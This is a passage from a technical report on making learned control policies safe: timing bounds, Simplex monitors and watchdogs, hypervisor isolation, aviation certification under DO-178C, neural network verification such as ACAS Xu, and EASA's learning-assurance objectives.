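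Such measurements can easily miss a rare condition. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) reports five runs of a network on a Jetson's main processor under heavy memory load. One run fell into a steady slow mode, which a test of only four runs might have missed.

### Bounding a small network

A small network on a simple core avoids most of these problems. Its program performs the same operations for every input, so an analyst can estimate its running time by doing little more than adding up the instruction times, provided the weights fit in on-chip memory with a fixed access time. Cao and colleagues' largest quadrotor policy takes only about 33,000 clock cycles.

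The worst-case execution time (WCET) of larger networks is harder to bound, mainly because of memory. In *An End-to-End DNN Inference Framework for the SpiNNaker2 Neuromorphic MPSoC* (2025), one layer of a network took 323 microseconds on an experimental chip, of which fetching the weights from main memory took 192 and the multiplication only 29. *MultiVic* (2025) describes a processor designed to address this problem. Each core has its own local memory, and the compiler fixes the time of every transfer in advance, so engineers can derive a WCET.

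The number format also affects the bound on a network's execution time. *Designing Neural Networks for Real-Time Systems* (2020) reports bounds for a network on a 50 MHz core built for timing analysis. The bound was 0.75 seconds with fixed-point numbers, which the core can process as integers, and 30 seconds with floating-point numbers.

ACETONE, a tool from the French research centre ONERA and its partners, turns a trained network into plain C code whose running time analysts can bound. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues extended it to several cores in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* (2026), partly because they consider aviation not yet ready for dedicated accelerators. For an image network, the bound was 29 billion cycles on one core, or 29 seconds at 1 GHz. Using four cores reduced the bound by only 8 percent because most of the computation was in two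 layers that the schedule did not split across cores.

The extended tool doesn't calculate how much the cores delay each other when they use memory at the same time, and relies on a margin to cover this delay. On a real four-core chip, one layer was far slower than usual in one of ten runs. The researchers could not compare this time with their bound because the analysis tool had no model of that chip and they had calculated the bound for another processor.

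### One control period

The policy doesn't need a bound on its execution time if the monitor, the backup controller and the rest of the trusted software each have one. The schedule below is an invented example for a single core and a control period of 10 milliseconds. The times for the trusted steps are their worst-case execution times (WCETs).

| Time in the period | Step |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 ms | Read the sensors and estimate the state |
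| 1 to 2 ms | Compute the backup command and store it |
| 2 to 7 ms | Run the policy, and stop it at 7 ms if it hasn't finished |
| 7 to 9 ms | Check the policy's command |
| 9 to 9.5 ms | Send the chosen command to the motors |
| 9.5 to 10 ms | Reserve |

The computer has to finish computing the backup command before the policy's command is due. If it started only after the monitor had rejected the policy's command, the backup could be ready at 10 milliseconds and reach the motors at 10.5, after the period had ended. The designer could reserve a millisecond for the backup after the check, but that would take a millisecond from the policy and leave no command to fall back on if the check overran. A monitor that solves a quadratic program or computes reachable sets must finish within the same two milliseconds, even in its slowest case.

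The monitor's prediction also has to cover the delay in this schedule. A command based on a measurement at 0 milliseconds takes effect at 9.5 milliseconds and lasts until the next one replaces it at 19.5. The rover in the Simplex section drove at 2 metres per second and might be accelerating, so a delay of 19.5 milliseconds adds about 8 centimetres to its stopping distance.

A watchdog is a timer that triggers an action unless a program responds in time. Here, if the policy has delivered no new command by 7 milliseconds, the watchdog goes off and the monitor sends the backup command, as it would after an unsafe proposal. Each command must include the number of its period so that the monitor can tell new commands from old ones. Chen, Feng and colleagues tested a similar rule by shutting down their quadcopter's main controller in flight. The monitor detected that commands had stopped arriving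 and switched to the backup.

The monitor can also hang, so it needs a watchdog that doesn't depend on it. Yen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Jiao*, describe one for robot arms. A separate program checks for regular signals from the controller. If they stop, it can cut power to the motors and apply the brakes, and the arm stays still until an operator confirms that it may restart. A quadrotor's watchdog has to start another flight controller instead. For an aircraft with a safety pilot, *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) requires a failed monitor to alert the pilot and hand over control automatically. *Application-layer Fault-Tolerance Protocols* (2016) warns that watchdogs fail too, through design errors or physical faults.

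### Separation in memory and time

Separation in memory means the policy cannot change the monitor's data or use its devices. The processor enforces this by checking every memory access against a table of permitted addresses. Separation in time means the policy cannot delay the monitor beyond its bound. On a single core, each program can have fixed time slots, as in the schedule above. With several cores, the monitor can have a core to itself, but the designer must also limit how much the other cores use the shared memory.

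The quadcopter that crashed had no such limit. Chen, Feng and colleagues repeated the attack with MemGuard, an addition to Linux that counts each core's memory accesses and pauses any core that uses up its allowance for the current interval. This time the quadcopter wobbled but stayed in the air.

Yen and colleagues tested separation on a robot arm that receives 1,000 commands per second. When the controller shared the system with image processing, 2.04 percent of cycles were more than 50 microseconds too long or too short, and the worst error was 321.5 microseconds. When the controller had its own cores and memory, the worst error was 32.8 microseconds. Each test lasted ten minutes, and the controller missed no cycles in either. Separation made the timing much more regular, but the tests do not establish a maximum possible error.

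### Where to put the monitor

Designers can separate the policy from the monitor with a second chip, a type-1 hypervisor, a partitioned operating system or FPGA logic. A type-1 hypervisor runs directly on the hardware, with the operating systems on top of it. A partitioned operating system gives each program fixed memory and fixed time slots, as the avionics standard ARINC 653 describes.

| Arrangement | Cost and weight | What policy and monitor still share |
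|---|---|---|
| Separate chips | A second computer with wiring and power supply | Battery, often sensors, the link between the chips |
| Type-1 hypervisor | No extra hardware, but fewer cores for each side and a difficult set-up | Hypervisor, main memory, power, clock |
| Partitioned operating system | No extra hardware, and one core can be enough | Operating system, processor, main memory, power, clock |
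| FPGA logic on the policy's chip | A chip with an FPGA, and a circuit to design and verify | Power, often clock and main memory |

Early Simplex systems ran both controllers and the monitor as programs under one operating system. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that a crash of this operating system can stop the monitor and the backup controller, leaving the machine unprotected. According to *S3A* (2012), the System-Level Simplex design moves the monitor and backup to an FPGA, so safety no longer depends on the operating system working correctly. *The System-Level Simplex Architecture* (2009) reports that this design kept an inverted pendulum safe despite deliberate faults in the controller software and the operating system.

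Moving only part of the monitor, as in TERMon's prototype, gives up some of this benefit.

For systems with only one processor, *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018) proposes restarting the whole computer after a fault. The computer can't compute new commands while it restarts, so the machine it controls must be able to stay safe without them for that long.

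The best choice depends largely on how much the monitor has to compute. A stored Lyapunov function needs only a few hundred bytes, so a second microcontroller can evaluate it while adding little weight and using little power. A monitor that processes laser scans may need a computer as large as the policy's. Yen and colleagues argue that, as robots gain more sensors, separate computers also become expensive and add wiring that can fail. A hypervisor is often more practical for these robots, although the monitor and policy then share more parts.

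### A pendulum and a rover under one hypervisor

Nesti and colleagues built two systems on AMD's Zynq UltraScale+, a chip that combines several processor cores with an FPGA. A hypervisor called CLARE divides the chip into a rich domain, which runs the learned policy under Linux, and a safe domain, which contains the monitor and the backup controller. Only the safe domain can command the motors.

| | Pendulum | Rover |
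|---|---|---|
| Safe domain | Erika3, a small real-time operating system, on one core | Reduced Linux on two cores |
| Monitor's sensors | Two angle encoders | Laser scanner |
| Control period | 4 ms | 100 ms |
| Backup takes over | When the instability index reaches 1 | When an obstacle enters a zone around the rover |
| Policy regains command | When the index falls below 0.1 | When the zone is clear, or after a stop when a person allows it |

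The first system is a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a freely swinging pole at its end. The policy, a network with 769 parameters, has to keep the pole upright. The monitor computes an instability index, xᵀPx, where x holds the two angles and their rates of change. The matrix P defines an ellipsoid of states that the backup should be able to recover from, and the index is 1 on the ellipsoid's surface. When somebody pushed the pendulum hard, the index rose, the backup steadied the pole, and the policy resumed.

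The monitor checks the current state instead of predicting the next one, so the Simplex proof doesn't apply, as Nesti and colleagues acknowledge. They left out the prediction because timing was tight and the problem never occurred in their tests. In simulations with the model's parameters varied by 5 percent, they found no state on the ellipsoid's surface that the backup failed to recover.

They measured these times over 10,000 samples:

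| Step | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Read the sensors | 0.8 µs | 2.4 µs |
| Send the state to the policy | 1.7 µs | 3.7 µs |
| Read the policy's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Compute the instability index | 0.2 µs | 0.4 µs |
| Decide which controller has command | 0.1 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Whole exchange, including the network | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The safe domain's steps take less than 13 microseconds in total, even if all the longest times coincide. The longest whole exchange finished only 24 microseconds before the end of the 4-millisecond period. This is a measured maximum, not a worst-case execution time (WCET), and the test covered only 10,000 periods, or 40 seconds. Even if the samples were independent, the result would be compatible with an average of one late answer every nine seconds, at 99 percent confidence. Cao and colleagues ran a larger network in 0.26 milliseconds on a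 much slower processor, so most of the delay probably came from Linux and the software that runs the network. But a late answer needn't endanger the pendulum, because the monitor also checks whether the policy's messages are fresh and can switch to the backup.

On the rover, the domains exchange data through two areas of shared memory, and each domain can write to only one of them. Over 99 percent of 10,000 64-byte test messages made the round trip within 10 microseconds, a negligible part of the 100-millisecond period. The main program in the safe domain, including its wait for the network's output, met the deadline in all 3,000 measured periods, or five minutes of driving.

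The rover's safe domain ran Linux because the drivers for its laser scanner and motors needed it. It also ran ROS 2, a widely used software package for robots, which Nesti and colleagues say sometimes behaved unexpectedly. Isolation kept the policy away from this software, but the software was still too complex to bound. Dividing the Ethernet and USB ports between the domains also took several attempts.

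The run at doubled speed, in which the rover wove towards the walls, was meant to simulate an attack. A message from outside, sent over the rich domain's network connection, doubled the policy's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The safe domain reduced the commands in both bends and on the straight stretch, briefly to 1 metre per second, and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

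### Attacks and shared faults

An attacker who controls the policy's operating system can send any command, send it late or send nothing, but the monitor already has to handle all of this from a bad policy. If the isolation holds, the attacker cannot switch off the monitor or command the motors directly, but can still keep triggering the backup until the mission fails, or steer the machine to the wrong place without breaking a safety rule. Nesti and colleagues tested little of this. They scaled the network's output, which they concede may not count as a proper cyber-attack, and did not try to break through the hypervisor.

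The channel between the two sides can still be attacked. Chen, Feng and colleagues flooded the port on which their quadcopter's trusted software received commands, and the quadcopter flew in widening circles. When its tilt error exceeded a limit, the monitor closed the channel and switched to the backup, which steadied the flight. A check for late messages alone might not have caught this attack, because messages kept arriving.

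On the rover, only the safe domain can access the laser scanner, so a compromised policy cannot alter the monitor's readings. But if the scanner itself gives false distances, both the policy and the monitor act on them.

A drop in the supply voltage can stop both domains at the same moment. If the chip's clock runs slow, it slows both the programs and any watchdog that uses the same clock, so the watchdog may not detect the delay. A watchdog with its own clock and power supply avoids this. A bug in the hypervisor could let the policy access the monitor's memory. Hypervisors of this kind are small, which makes such bugs less likely but doesn't rule them out. Nesti and colleagues didn't test any of these faults.

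A second computer of the same kind protects against a broken part, but not against a design mistake that both share. For this reason, *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends different algorithms or different types of sensor. On the rover, a separate bumper switch wired to the motor supply could stop the wheels even if the scanner, the hypervisor and both copies of Linux had failed, but only after the rover had touched something.

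## What existing standards require and where a learned policy falls short

An airliner's maker has to convince an aviation authority that every system on board is safe enough before the aircraft may carry passengers. The standards for showing this are designed for software that people write and can explain in every part. The code that runs a learned policy is short and regular, but nobody can explain the policy's weights in this way.

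### From a hazard to the code

To certify aircraft software, engineers first list the ways each of the aircraft's functions could fail, then classify each failure by its worst effect. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) limits how often each class of failure may occur. Under its guidance for large aeroplanes, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a failure that would kill several people must be "extremely improbable", meaning no more than about once in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

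Regulators derived that number from the accident rate of large aircraft at the time, which was about one serious accident per million flight hours. Roughly a tenth of these accidents resulted from failures of onboard systems, or 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for all systems together. Regulators divided this rate among an assumed 100 or so possible catastrophic failures per aircraft, which gives 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

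Besides making a catastrophe improbable, a design must ensure that no single failure can cause one, however rare that failure is. If a policy and its monitor share a power supply, and losing both would crash the aircraft, the design is unacceptable even if the supply is very reliable.

The probabilities apply to failures such as a broken sensor. A programming mistake is present from the first flight and has the same effect whenever the same situation arises. The FAA calls it an error, not a failure, and sets no probability for it. Engineers can find errors in a simple system by testing every state. Complex systems have too many states for that, so the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned work to find and correct errors. The worse the possible consequences, the more rigorous this work has to be.

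The design assurance level (DAL) expresses that rigour. ARP4754B covers the development of whole systems, DO-178C covers software, and DO-254 covers electronic hardware, including circuits on an FPGA. ARP4754B is recent enough that engineers are still learning to apply it. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) explains the standard further.

DO-178C consists mainly of objectives, which are results that developers must demonstrate. The table combines the FAA's probability limits with the number of objectives at each level and the test coverage listed in Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*. Each level also requires the coverage for the levels below it.

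| Worst effect of a failure | Limit per flight hour | DAL | DO-178C objectives | Coverage added at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 | Every condition within a decision; compiled program checked against source code |
| Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 | Both outcomes of every decision |
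| Major: much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 | Every statement; abnormal inputs; data and control links between components |
| Minor: slightly smaller safety margins | 10⁻³ | D | 26 | Every requirement |
| None | no limit | E | 0 | None |

Meeting all 71 objectives is evidence that the developers searched for errors as thoroughly as the hazard warrants, but it does not prove that the program fails less than once in a billion hours. A long record of successful flights therefore can't simply replace the objectives, though the FAA considers other methods that an applicant proposes.

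The level depends on what the software does, not on how it works. If a learned policy sets the rotor thrust of an air taxi and nothing checks its commands, a wrong command could kill everyone on board, so the policy needs Level A. The same network might need only Level D if it suggested an economical cruising speed to a pilot. A palm-sized drone in an empty field can hardly hurt anyone, so its software would not need one of the higher levels.

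The standards for cars and industrial equipment use similar scales. ISO 26262 for cars has four levels, from ASIL A to ASIL D, and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment has four, from SIL 1 to SIL 4. In both, the strictest level limits dangerous random hardware failures to fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour. *Integration-First Structural Coverage for Embedded Software* (2026) treats both standards as sharing DO-178C's principles for software tests, which are that developers measure which code the tests have run, and trace and justify every gap. A learned policy therefore meets much the same difficulties in a car or a factory as in an aircraft.

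### What coverage reveals in ordinary code

Structural coverage measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. The tests come from the requirements, so if no test reaches a piece of code, either a requirement or a test is missing, or the code does something that isn't required.

*Research on Software Test Coverage Analysis Methods Under DO-178C* explains the measures with a rule of the form "A or (B and C)". A rover's monitor might use such a rule to brake if an obstacle is close, or if the rover is fast and turning. One test in which the rover brakes runs every statement. A second test, in which it does not brake, covers both outcomes of the decision. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that each condition can change the outcome on its own. Four tests are enough here:

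| Obstacle close | Fast | Turning | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | yes |
| no | no | yes | no |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two tests differ only in speed, the first and third only in turning, and the second and fourth only in the distance to the obstacle. If a programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", the rover would brake in the second test, which would expose the mistake. Two tests that only covered both outcomes could miss it. Testing all combinations would take eight tests here and over a million for 20 conditions, whereas MC/DC can often be achieved with one more test than there are conditions. NASA describes MC/DC as a compromise between rigour and effort.

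Measuring coverage does find gaps in testing. *Implementation of the Collision Avoidance System for DO-178C Compliance* (2025) reports that the first tests of a conventional program reached only 62 percent of the statements in one file and 39 percent of the branches. The code they missed included a function for recognising invalid numbers, which the design software had generated automatically.

### What a small fixed network can meet

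Cao and colleagues' 4×4 cart-pole policy is a good test case because it has only 45 numbers, which never change after training.

A learned policy can easily meet several requirements. The same measurements always produce the same force. Engineers can easily bound the worst-case execution time, as the previous section explained, and the program can reserve its 40 bytes of working memory in advance. Comparing the compiled program with its source code is no harder than it is for any other short piece of arithmetic.

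In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) went through the DO-178C objectives one by one for a network whose training ends before flight. They found that planning, version control and quality assurance work as they do for other software, at every level. They excluded networks that keep learning in operation, such as the policy that Phan and colleagues retrained while the backup controller drove.

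A learned policy can partly meet the robustness requirement. From Level C upwards, tests must show that the program behaves acceptably when given abnormal inputs. A broken sensor might deliver "not a number". Any calculation passes this value on, so it would go through every layer of the network and reach the motor. A few lines of ordinary code in front of the network can reject such values and limit the others to their normal range. But the network can also react badly to a valid input, which a range check can't prevent.

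### Requirements, traceability and review

Engineers can write a high-level requirement for the cart-pole policy, for example that the pole must stay within 12 degrees of upright. Such requirements are harder to write for networks that process images. The requirement "Detect every person on the landing pad" does not define what a person looks like from above, so engineers have to define that through the training images. Cofer (2023), an engineer at the avionics maker Collins Aerospace, asks how anyone could show that the requirements and the training data are complete.

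DO-178C then requires low-level requirements detailed enough for a programmer to write code from. For a conventional controller, these could be a formula and a limit on the torque. A network has no such intermediate description. Dmitriev and colleagues propose to treat the trained network itself as the low-level requirements, much as aviation already does with design models from which engineers derive code. The code then matches its requirements almost by definition, but somebody still has to show that the 45 numbers that make up those requirements keep the pole within 12 degrees.

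The usual evidence for this is traceability. Developers link each high-level requirement to the low-level requirements, code and tests that fulfil it, and link each piece of code back to a requirement. In a conventional program, the line that limits the torque exists because of a requirement about the motor. The network's 17th weight has no individual purpose. It influences the force in almost every situation, together with the other 44 numbers, and a training algorithm chose it because the whole set scored well. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that developers cannot achieve this traceability for a network.

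People also have to review the low-level requirements for accuracy and consistency. A reviewer can read 45 numbers in a minute but would not notice if one had the wrong sign. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest that test data could support the review, as simulation does for design models.

Storing a network's weights in a separate data file does not avoid the problem. DO-178C allows such files for data such as configuration tables, but developers must verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. This is practical for a few settings, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for large networks.

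### One test covers the whole program

The hidden layers of a typical small network need only a few lines of code:

```
for each neuron:
    sum = bias
    for each input:
        sum = sum + weight × input
    if sum < 0:
        sum = 0
```

These are ReLU neurons because the last step replaces negative sums with zero. A single test input runs every statement. If at least one neuron has a negative sum and another a positive one, the test also covers both outcomes of the only "if". Because that "if" has only one condition, the test also achieves MC/DC. One input can therefore give this code the coverage required for the most safety-critical functions on an airliner. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly picked input was enough.

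If tests of a learned policy reached 100 percent code coverage and somebody replaced its weights with random numbers, the coverage report would most likely still show 100 percent. Coverage requires tests to run the branches of the code, which determine most of the behaviour of ordinary software, but it does not measure the weights that determine a network's behaviour.

Engineers could count the network's own branches instead. Eight hidden ReLU neurons have up to 2⁸ = 256 combinations of on (positive sum) and off. Each combination that can occur applies a different linear formula to the measurements. Two layers of 32 neurons have up to 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion, which is too many to test. Even testing every combination once would not show that each formula gives good commands everywhere it applies, because one test checks a formula at only one point.

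This failure matters because structural coverage is one of the main ways to look for unintended behavior in software. In *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2020), Cofer quotes DO-178C's aim of providing "confidence in the absence of unintended functionality", which is required in addition to showing that the software does what it should. In a demonstration, Cofer's team steered an aircraft along a runway at four in the afternoon with a network they had deliberately trained badly, using only images taken in the morning. Without a monitor, its steering was unsafe. A reviewer could not have found the problem in its code, because a network trained on a full day of images can have exactly the same code.

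### Level D and the industry's list of gaps

The objectives for low-level requirements and structural coverage do not apply at Level D, so Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a fixed network can meet every Level D objective under the existing rules. But Level D only covers functions whose failure would have a minor effect, such as slightly more work for the crew, so this conclusion is of little use for a policy that flies the aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* that other researchers have shown a few learned functions, such as recognising runway signs, to be compatible with the existing process up to Level C. They write that the standard methods are not sufficient beyond that.

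The industry reached a similar diagnosis itself. In 2019, SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE, which publish many of aviation's standards, set up a joint committee on machine learning. Its statement of concerns, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), compares the existing standards with the way engineers develop learned components. It has the numbers AIR6988 and ER-022. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the committee, reduces the gap to three broken assumptions:

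| What existing standards assume | What happens with a learned component |
|---|---|
| Engineers design from knowledge, using requirements and models | The design comes from data |
| People design software and hardware so that other people can understand and audit them | People cannot directly understand the trained model |
| Engineers can trace source code to functional requirements | The low-level design cannot be traced directly to what the function needs |

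These gaps exist whatever the size of the network. Even the 45-number policy, which is simpler than most aircraft software, has them. The committee chose to write a new standard, ARP6983, rather than reinterpret the old ones.

### Proving properties of a network

A natural reply is that people do not need to understand a network if a computer can prove that it behaves correctly.

A toy network shows how such a proof works. It takes an input x between −1 and 1 and outputs the sum of two ReLU neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1.

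1. The program first bounds each neuron separately. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 and 2. This is true but too loose to prove the property.
2. The program then splits the problem by whether the first neuron is on or off. If x is positive, the second neuron is 0 and the output is at most 1. If x is negative, the first neuron is 0 and the output is again at most 1.
3. Both cases satisfy the property, so it holds for every input.

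Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 neurons could need up to 2³⁰⁰ of them, a number with 91 digits. Good programs avoid most splits by computing tighter bounds, but *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows an algorithm that is fast in every case.

The classic test for this approach is ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system that the backup networks in Mehmood and colleagues' F-16 simulations imitate. Its designers computed the best advice for every combination of distances, directions and speeds in advance and stored it in a lookup table. According to Christensen and colleagues, the horizontal table still exceeded 2 gigabytes after the designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory.

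Researchers therefore trained networks to imitate the table, which reduced its size by a factor of about 1,000, according to *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (Bak and Tran, 2022). There are 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each has six layers of 50 neurons and outputs one of five advisories: no turn, a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). Each network has about 13,300 parameters, so all 45 take up about 2.4 megabytes when stored as 32-bit numbers.

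In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues presented Reluplex, the first solver of its kind built for neural networks, and used it to check ten properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. One property is that the system commands a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished.

### Why a correct answer can still end in a collision

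Properties like these are open-loop, meaning they concern a single output from the network and do not cover the aircraft's movement or the advice that follows a second later.

Suppose two aircraft approach each other head-on at 600 feet per second each, and the network on one of them commands a weak turn whenever the distance is 5,000 feet or less. The network satisfies the property at all those distances. But at 5,000 feet, only 4.2 seconds remain before the aircraft meet, and in that time the turn moves the aircraft about 136 feet to the side. In aviation, a separation of less than 500 feet at the same altitude counts as a near mid-air collision. To gain 500 feet, the aircraft would have to start turning about 8 seconds before the meeting point, when the two are 9,600 feet apart.

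Bak and Tran therefore checked the closed loop, in which the networks' advice moves the aircraft and the new positions determine the next advice. Their method works backwards from the collision:

1. The program rounds positions, headings and speeds to a grid before the networks receive them, so the networks can receive only a finite number of inputs.
2. It takes a small region of states in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart at the same altitude.
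3. It calculates all the states from which a given turn command would lead into that region one second later.
4. It runs the networks on the rounded versions of these earlier states and keeps only those for which they really give that command.
5. It repeats the last two steps. If no earlier states remain, this region is unreachable. If the program arrives at a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system is not yet active, it has found a complete path to a collision.

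The method only has to run the networks, so their size and structure hardly matter. If it finds a path to a collision, refining the grid shows whether rounding caused it. Bak and Tran refined the grid until they found collisions that also happened with the original networks without rounding.

The analysis assumed that the sensors were perfect, the aircraft followed every advisory exactly and at once, and the other aircraft flew straight at constant speed. Real flights would be harder for the system. Restricting the range of the aircraft's own speed made it possible to prove the rounded system safe. The result applies to networks that imitate an early prototype, not to the finished ACAS Xu.

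Other closed-loop studies had more favourable results. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance*, analysed ten encounters at equal altitude and proved all of them safe, even with some uncertainty about the starting positions. This is consistent with Bak and Tran's result, because they searched the whole operating range and needed only one unsafe encounter to disprove safety. *Towards Verification of Neural Networks for Small Unmanned Aircraft Collision Avoidance* (2020) describes another set of networks, whose advice sometimes changed with tiny changes in the input. The aircraft still could not collide, because later advice compensated for these changes.

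A network that passes open-loop checks can still cause a collision, and one that fails them can be safe. For a control policy, only a closed-loop proof addresses the safety requirement, and that proof needs a model of the machine, as a monitor does.

### Storing the network's mistakes

Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, avoid most of the mathematics. They run the network on every entry of the original table and store each entry it gets wrong in a list. In flight, the program checks this list first and runs the network only if the list has no entry. The combination, which they call a Safety Net, matches the table at every grid point however bad the network is, because a worse network only makes the list longer.

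They built one for each of two simplified, openly available versions of the collision avoidance system:

| | Horizontal advice | Vertical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40, together 3.2 MiB | 9, together 1.4 MiB |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| List of corrections | 1.5 MiB | 221.4 MiB |
| Time per answer on a desktop processor | 20 µs | 46 µs |

Both would fit into the flight computer's 512 megabytes, and the system has a second for each answer. The vertical list is large because the table's nine parts have about 4 million entries each, so an error rate of 2.2 percent leaves about 800,000 corrections. The format is also wasteful, at about 280 bytes per correction. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a compact format would shrink the whole vertical system to 20 MiB.

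This nearly meets the requirement that developers verify all behaviour, but the guarantee applies only to the grid points. In flight, the program rounds the measured state to the nearest point, whereas the original system interpolates between points. An earlier version from 2021 proved agreement across whole regions between grid points, but only for two fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same altitude. The simplified systems are also much smaller than the real ones. Christensen and colleagues estimate that part of the full horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 in theirs.

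Agreement with the table does not show that the table is safe. The method also requires a table, which ACAS Xu has because its designers had already solved the problem and wanted a network only to save memory. A drone policy trained by reinforcement learning has no list of correct commands to compare the network with.

### Verification tools in 2026

Verification programs have improved greatly since Reluplex. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) compared 13 of them on rented computers, most of which had a graphics processor. The ACAS Xu task now consists of 186 questions, with four properties checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each. Three programs answered all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per question. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47.

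*Bounding the Black Box* puts the practical limit of such proofs at a few thousand neurons. The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, has exceeded that limit, completing all 18 proofs for an image network with 138 million parameters. However, each of these proofs covers only small changes to one image, from a single altered pixel to slight changes in every pixel. Much smaller networks can be harder to verify. The best program answered 63 percent of 60 difficult questions about image classifiers.

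The control results are more relevant here and include closed-loop properties. One task used a learned controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, together with a learned Lyapunov function. Two programs settled all 80 questions about whether the function decreases as required, confirming it in 68 cases and refuting it in 12. No other program proved any case. The task replaced the quadrotor's equations of motion with a small network trained to imitate them, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

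In another task, programs had to determine whether learned safety certificates, which play the same role as a barrier function, are valid everywhere in a bounded state space. The machines had two to six state variables. Three programs solved all 12 cases, finding six certificates valid and six faulty. In 2025, Henzinger and colleagues had given up checking one of their learned barrier functions after two hours. The networks differ, so comparing these results doesn't directly measure progress, but checking a small certificate before the flight now looks realistic.

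In the competition's main track, eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer and the fourth-placed program had 94. Vibecheck, a program written largely by AI, came second and had none. In aviation, developers must qualify a tool before its result may replace a check they would otherwise carry out, and errors like these make qualification difficult. One solution, which Ladner and colleagues name as a long-term goal, is to make the programs output their proofs. A much simpler program could then check each proof, as in Sha's sorting example.

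Rounding is another obstacle. Many of these programs assume exact arithmetic, while the onboard computer rounds every result. For a motor command, a small safety margin can absorb the difference. But the ACAS Xu networks score each advisory and choose the one with the lowest score, so if two scores are almost equal, a rounding error can turn "left" into "right". The proof therefore has to cover the network as it will fly, including any compression to 8-bit weights.

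For a small policy with few state variables, a closed-loop proof could serve much of the purpose of coverage. If the machine provably never leaves the constraint set, unexpected behavior encoded in the policy's weights cannot break a safety rule, though it may have other effects. But engineers have to repeat this proof whenever they retrain the policy, which they don't have to do with the proof for a Simplex monitor.

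## New rules written for machine learning

Developers can record the data, program and settings that produced a neural network's weights, even though nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Aviation authorities and standards bodies are basing new rules on this kind of evidence, which they call learning assurance. As of early December 2026, none of these rules is binding, and the drafts closest to completion leave out reinforcement learning, the method behind many learned control policies.

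The documents differ in legal force. An EU regulation is law. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) supplements it with acceptable means of compliance and guidance. The former are ways of meeting the law that the agency has agreed to in advance, and the latter explains what it expects. An industry standard such as DO-178C has no legal force of its own, but EASA and the FAA both accept it as a means of compliance.

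### Evidence about data and training

EASA defines learning assurance as planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in a learning process. The work has to give adequate confidence that the trained component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it copes with new or slightly disturbed inputs. EASA's guidance divides this into numbered objectives. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe the main ones:

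| Objective | What the developer has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and check the data against them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Set performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect real operation |
| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the safety evidence relies on them |
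| LM-04 | Give a numerical bound on how well the model generalises |
| LM-06 | Document every conversion for the onboard computer and show that none degrades the model |

These records link each version of a model to the training run that produced it and the data used. An investigator can trace an error to a batch of mislabelled images, for example, though not to a line of code.

Objective LM-04 is the most mathematical. A model generalises if it does about as well on new inputs as on those it was trained with. Suppose a network gets a share ê of n test inputs wrong, and the developer drew these inputs independently from real operation and kept them out of training. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, its true error rate e then satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

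e ≤ ê + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

With 10,000 test inputs and 99 percent confidence (δ = 0.01), the margin after the plus sign is 1.5 percentage points. To narrow it to 0.1 points, the developer needs 2.3 million inputs.

The margin is much larger if the developer knows only the error rate on the training data. Training picks one network out of a huge number of candidates, and the one it picks may fit the data by luck. If the weights occupy k bits, there are at most 2ᵏ candidates, and the margin becomes

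√( (k·ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

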